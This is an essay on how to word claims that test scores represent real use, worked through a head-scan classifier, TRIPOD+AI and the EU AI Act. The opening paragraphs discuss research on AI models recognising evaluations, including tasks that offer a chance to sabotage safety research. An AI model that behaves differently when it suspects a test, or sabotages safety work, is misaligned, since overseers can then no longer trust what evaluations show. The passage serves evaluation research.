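Making a test more realistic can remove only some of the clues that it is a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) distinguish suspicion caused by the environment, such as a tool that returns implausible results, from suspicion caused by the task. To measure only the effect of the environment, they took ordinary programming tasks from their own institute's use of Claude Code, a coding agent, and ran the same tasks in an improved simulation. When models had to pick the simulated session from a pair, the best was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than guessing.

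The same simulation was much less convincing when the task gave the model a chance to sabotage safety research. All the models tested judged these sessions more test-like than real ones. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise attributes evaluation awareness to how plausible the task is, not how realistic the scenario is.

Souly and colleagues point out that a test containing suspicious tasks can still represent a model's behaviour in use if the same tasks occur equally often there, because they will look just as suspicious to the model. But people probably don't yet give models many of the most dangerous tasks, so there is no real traffic to match. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a compromise in which developers replay a real session and add the test request at the end. The context is then real, but the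 developers still choose the request, so the result cannot show how often the misbehaviour will occur in use.

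## How to word a claim of representativeness

A well-designed test may still not support the claims people make about it. For example, replaying past ChatGPT conversations gives useful evidence about a new model's replies to ChatGPT users, but little about its work as an agent. Developers can often correct such a mismatch by narrowing their claim, without collecting more data. Psychologists have long had to justify what they conclude from intelligence and aptitude tests, and Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt the psychologists' method to machine learning.

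### Scores as part of an argument

The method follows Michael Kane's work on educational testing. A score is neither valid nor invalid by itself, but an inference from it can be either. If M is the measured score, A a set of assumptions and I the conclusion, the argument has the form

M and A → I

Anyone who wants to draw the conclusion goes through four steps:

1. State the conclusion exactly, including what it covers.
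2. List the conditions under which the score would support it.
3. Collect evidence for and against each condition.
4. Narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports, then check the narrower version in the same way.

Kane compares the steps of such an argument to the spans of a bridge, which is useless if one span fails. Developers should therefore work on the weakest condition. With a large random split, this is rarely the number of validation examples, although that is often the easiest to increase.

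Freiesleben and Zezulka describe five kinds of inference. The table applies them to a classifier that detects bleeding in head scans and was right for 95% of its test patients.

| Inference | Conclusion about the classifier | Conditions it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | It is right for about 95% of patients from the same source | The test data are independent of the model, i.i.d. and numerous enough |
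| Extrapolation | It does as well on other relevant datasets | Performance is stable across related problems and distributions, and the score is informative about other measures |
| Conceptualization | It is 95% accurate at detecting bleeding | The test captures the real task, the data represent each class, and the measure reflects success |
| Predictability | No model could do better | Developers have tried varied models on enough data, and the data include the relevant features |
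| Decision | A hospital should use it to decide which scans to read first | The decision rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair to subgroups and has no harmful wider effects |

A claim needs support only for the inferences it relies on. For example, a hospital can decide to use the classifier without showing that no better one is possible.

The conceptualization conditions concern what the score means, so more data of the same kind cannot establish them. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, although about 20% of its photographs could reasonably have several. To allow for this, its competition counted a model as right if the label was among the model's five guesses. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" would count as a success, but five plausible guesses that left out the label, such as two other kinds of schnauzer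 and a street sign behind the dog, would not. Similarly, if the scan classifier's labels come from radiologists' reports, the 95% measures agreement with the reports, including any mistakes in them.

Freiesleben and Zezulka use the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 to show how to narrow a claim about predictability. Researchers submitted 160 models that predicted outcomes for 15-year-olds, such as school grades, from a long-running survey of 4,242 families. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for layoffs. These results support a claim about how well the submitted models predicted these outcomes from this survey, but not the broader claim that nobody can predict how people's lives will turn out.

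The evidence against that conclusion is fairly strong. The survey had 12,942 features, about three for every family, so there may have been too little data to learn from. Interviews with 40 of the families also revealed relevant facts missing from the survey. For example, one child with better grades than predicted had strong support from people outside the immediate family. In another study, predictions of hourly wages for people in their forties scored 0.53. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore claim only that models can predict many life outcomes better than chance, but will probably predict them poorly with the data usually available.

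### A form of words

Most claims about validation scores combine a generalization with an extrapolation to future use. Developers can state both in this form:

> The model scored [result and interval] on [number] [units] that we drew [how] from [population] between [dates]. No [unit] appears in both the training data and this set. We had already scored [number] earlier versions of the model on this set. The set contains too few [subgroups] to judge how well the model does on them. We expect the result to hold for [intended use] as long as [assumption], because [evidence]. This claim expires on [date], or earlier if [event].

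The claim should name a population that somebody could list, such as "patients who had a head scan at this hospital in 2025". "Head scans" is too vague, because a reader could take it to include scans from anywhere. The claim should also state the unit of the split, so that readers know what was new to the model. If the developers split by scan, the result may hold only for further scans of the same patients.

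The interval widens with the number of earlier versions. With 10,000 patients, 40 versions listed in advance raise the margin from 1.4 percentage points to 1.9, and versions designed from earlier scores can raise it further. Developers can also fix a minimum subgroup size before they see the results. A minimum of 400 patients, for instance, keeps every subgroup's margin within 6.8 points.

The assumption about future use has to be specific enough that someone could find out it is false. "As long as the hospital keeps its current scanners" is specific enough, whereas "as long as the data remain similar" is too vague to check. The date on which the claim lapses states a limit that applies to any model in a changing setting. Van Calster and colleagues write that every prediction model has an expiry date, which its developers usually leave unstated.

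### One scan classifier at two hospitals

Suppose developers advertise the scan classifier as "95% accurate on unseen data". They trained it on patients from one hospital, Northfield, and tested it on 10,000 other patients there. If they kept good records, they could claim this instead:

> We drew 10,000 patients at random from the 60,000 who had a head scan at Northfield between January 2023 and December 2025, and used one scan from each. The classifier agreed with the radiologist's report about bleeding for 95% of them (95% confidence interval 93.6% to 96.4%). It detected 90% of the 1,000 cases of bleeding (85.7% to 94.3%) and correctly reported no bleeding for 95.6% of the other 9,000 patients (94.1% to 97.0%). We trained it only on the other 50,000 patients and did not test any earlier version on this sample. The sample includes only 60 children, too few to judge accuracy for children.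 Accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the three years, so we expect similar results for adults at Northfield in 2027 as long as the hospital keeps its scanners, its rules for ordering scans and its reporting standards. This claim expires at the end of 2027, or earlier if any of these change or if a check of 1,000 random scans finds more than 70 mistakes.

The separate figures for patients with and without bleeding are needed because a program that never reported bleeding would be 90% accurate on this sample. The limit is 70 mistakes because fewer than 1% of such checks will exceed it if the error rate stays at 5%, but about 87% will if the rate rises to 8%.

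None of this evidence comes from a second hospital, Southgate. The developers could say:

> Nobody has measured the classifier's accuracy at Southgate. The Northfield result justifies testing it there, but not relying on it. Southgate uses different scanners, and about 2% of its scanned patients have bleeding, compared with 10% at Northfield. Before clinical use, we will test the classifier on 200 randomly chosen Southgate patients with bleeding and 800 without, using Northfield's definition of bleeding.

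Even if the classifier detected the same share of patients with the condition at Southgate as at Northfield, and cleared the same share of those without it, it would be less useful at Southgate. Its accuracy there would be about 95.4%, but only 29% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 69% at Northfield.

The plan to test 200 patients with bleeding and 800 without is better than testing 1,000 patients drawn at random. A random sample would include only about 20 patients with bleeding, so the margin on the share of bleeds detected would be 30 points. With 200, it is 9.6 points, and the margin for patients without bleeding is 4.8. The testers can then combine the two rates using Southgate's own share of patients with bleeding. The result would support a claim about Southgate in the same form as the one about Northfield, but a claim about a third hospital would need its own evidence.

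### What TRIPOD+AI and the EU AI Act require

Guidelines and laws already require some parts of such a claim. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report about any medical prediction model. The list came from two rounds of surveys, the second with 200 participants from 27 countries, and a meeting to agree on the final items.

The European Union's AI Act sets data requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many medical devices and systems used in hiring. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, training, validation and testing data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the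 system, to the extent that purpose requires.

| Part of the claim | TRIPOD+AI | Article 10 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Setting, number and location of centres, and who was eligible | Origin of the data, and characteristics of the intended setting |
| How and when sampled | Sources and dates | Collection process, but not dates |
| Unit of the split | How researchers divided the data, with no participant in both parts | Not mentioned |
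| Earlier looks at the data | How researchers tuned the model, but not how often they looked | Not mentioned |
| Interval | Yes, including for key subgroups | Only "appropriate statistical properties" |
| Subgroups too small to judge | Readers can tell from the subgroup intervals | Gaps in the data that prevent compliance |
| Assumption about future use | Representativeness, and limits on generalisability | Assumptions about what the data measure and represent |
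| When the claim lapses | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

TRIPOD+AI is a guide to reporting, and Collins and colleagues state that it is not a tool for judging quality. Researchers with an unrepresentative sample can still follow it fully if they report that the sample was unrepresentative. This is useful because readers can then judge the claim themselves. A weakness is that the separate checklist for abstracts includes the setting and confidence intervals but not limitations, so someone who reads only the abstract may never learn that the sample was unrepresentative.

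Researchers can also mislead readers by giving a test the wrong name. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (Debray, Collins and colleagues, 2023), a related guideline for data from several hospitals or studies, notes that people often wrongly describe a random split as external validation. For a large dataset, it suggests splitting by hospital instead or, better still, holding back each hospital in turn.

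Unlike a reporting guideline, the AI Act requires representative data, but it does not define how representative the data must be. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) lists "sufficiently representative datasets" among the Act's core concepts that are undefined or unclear. The standard depends on the intended purpose, so Northfield's data might be enough for a classifier that only Northfield will use but would be much harder to defend for one on sale to every hospital in the EU.

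Article 10 also allows a combination of datasets to meet the standard when a single one does not. That makes sense for training, where data from one hospital can fill gaps in data from another. It is risky for testing because the rule, read literally, could let developers make up for an unrepresentative test set with representative training data, which would not correct the test score.

### When the EU requirement takes effect

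The first high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days before, partly because the technical standards were late. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The regulation did not change the wording about representative data. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that companies that follow the standards, once the EU has published them, will be presumed to comply. The standards may therefore settle what "sufficiently representative" means in practice.

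The scan classifier may never have to meet the requirement. If the developers start selling it before August 2028, the high-risk rules will apply only if they later change its design significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The July regulation also allows the European Commission to limit some requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection.

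A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would change more. It would make the EU's medical device rules the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026). The high-risk requirements would then no longer apply to AI medical devices unless the Commission later reinstated them, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*.

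### Recurring local validation

A lapse date is only useful if someone tests the model again. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), a letter in *Nature Medicine*, proposes that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it and at regular intervals afterwards. This would replace the common practice of treating an external validation as the final test before a model goes into use. The letter cites differences between hospitals and years, and also argues that developers now update models often, so one test elsewhere is weak evidence about the version a hospital is using.

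When a claim is about Southgate hospital alone, a doctor there learns more from a test on 1,000 Southgate patients than from one on 100,000 patients elsewhere. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) also argue for evaluating medical AI locally.

Local tests can be slow, however, because small hospitals have few cases. If Southgate scans 2,500 people a year and 2% have bleeding, it will take two years to collect 100 cases, the minimum under a common rule of thumb, and the model or the patients may have changed by then. Testing is also harder once doctors act on the model's output, because successful treatment can make correct predictions look wrong. *From bedside to bench* also warns that validation after deployment has its own challenges, but agrees that external validation has to be repeated as patients and care change.

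Hospitals can avoid the problem of doctors' reactions, at least before release, with a silent test, in which the model runs on current patients but nobody treating them sees its output. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends a silent test after a test on the hospital's own past records. It also recommends more validation for models that will be used more widely. A model for one hospital needs local tests, while one for many hospitals also needs tests across hospitals.

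This is a better rule than replacing external validation altogether. External tests at many hospitals show how much a model's performance varies, which helps a new hospital decide whether a local test is worth running.

### Whether the qualifications empty the claim

The Northfield claim is far longer than "95% accurate on unseen data", and it covers only adults at one hospital for one year. Someone could object that a claim with so many qualifications isn't worth making.

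In fact, the longer claim rules out more. If Northfield changes nothing and a random check of 1,000 adult scans finds 120 mistakes, the claim is wrong. Developers who promised 95% on "unseen data" could reply that they meant other unseen data. The objection does apply to vague qualifications. If a claim holds only "as long as the data remain similar", the developers can blame any failure on a change in the data, so no result could count against the claim.

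The qualified claim is also enough to settle some decisions. Mukundan and colleagues suggest that when the evidence supports only a range of values, regulators should ask whether the proposed action is justified throughout that range. Suppose Northfield uses the classifier only to decide which scans radiologists read first. Radiologists still read every scan, so the classifier is probably worth using whether it detects 86% or 94% of bleeding. If the hospital instead sent patients home without a radiologist reading their scans, it would miss between 6 and 14 of every 100 cases of bleeding, which would be hard to defend even at the low end.

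### Readers who skip the qualifications

The opposite worry is that readers will remember the 95% and forget the qualifications. Collins and colleagues cite reviews that found overinterpretation, or "spin", in studies of prediction models. This is evidence that researchers overstate their results, not that readers ignore careful wording, but it suggests that qualifications are easily lost.

Developers can make the limits of a claim harder to drop by naming the population in the same clause as the number. For example, they could write, "The classifier was right for 95% of a sample of Northfield's patients from 2023 to 2025, and nobody has tested it elsewhere." If a journalist cuts the second half, readers still learn that the figure comes from one hospital. Developers can also avoid calling a model "validated". Debray and colleagues point out that the word "validation" misleadingly suggests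 a yes-or-no answer.

Some people will not read even a well-worded claim, so its limits should also affect what people can do with the model. Mukundan and colleagues propose that institutions write a "Validity Case" for each claim they use to justify decisions about people. It would state the claim, the evidence, the permitted uses and what the institution might have to do if the evidence turns out not to support the claim, such as restrict the use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider past decisions. Northfield could build some of these limits into its software, so that the classifier rejects children's scans and stops working at the end of 2027 unless someone has tested it again. These limits would then apply even if doctors had not read them.
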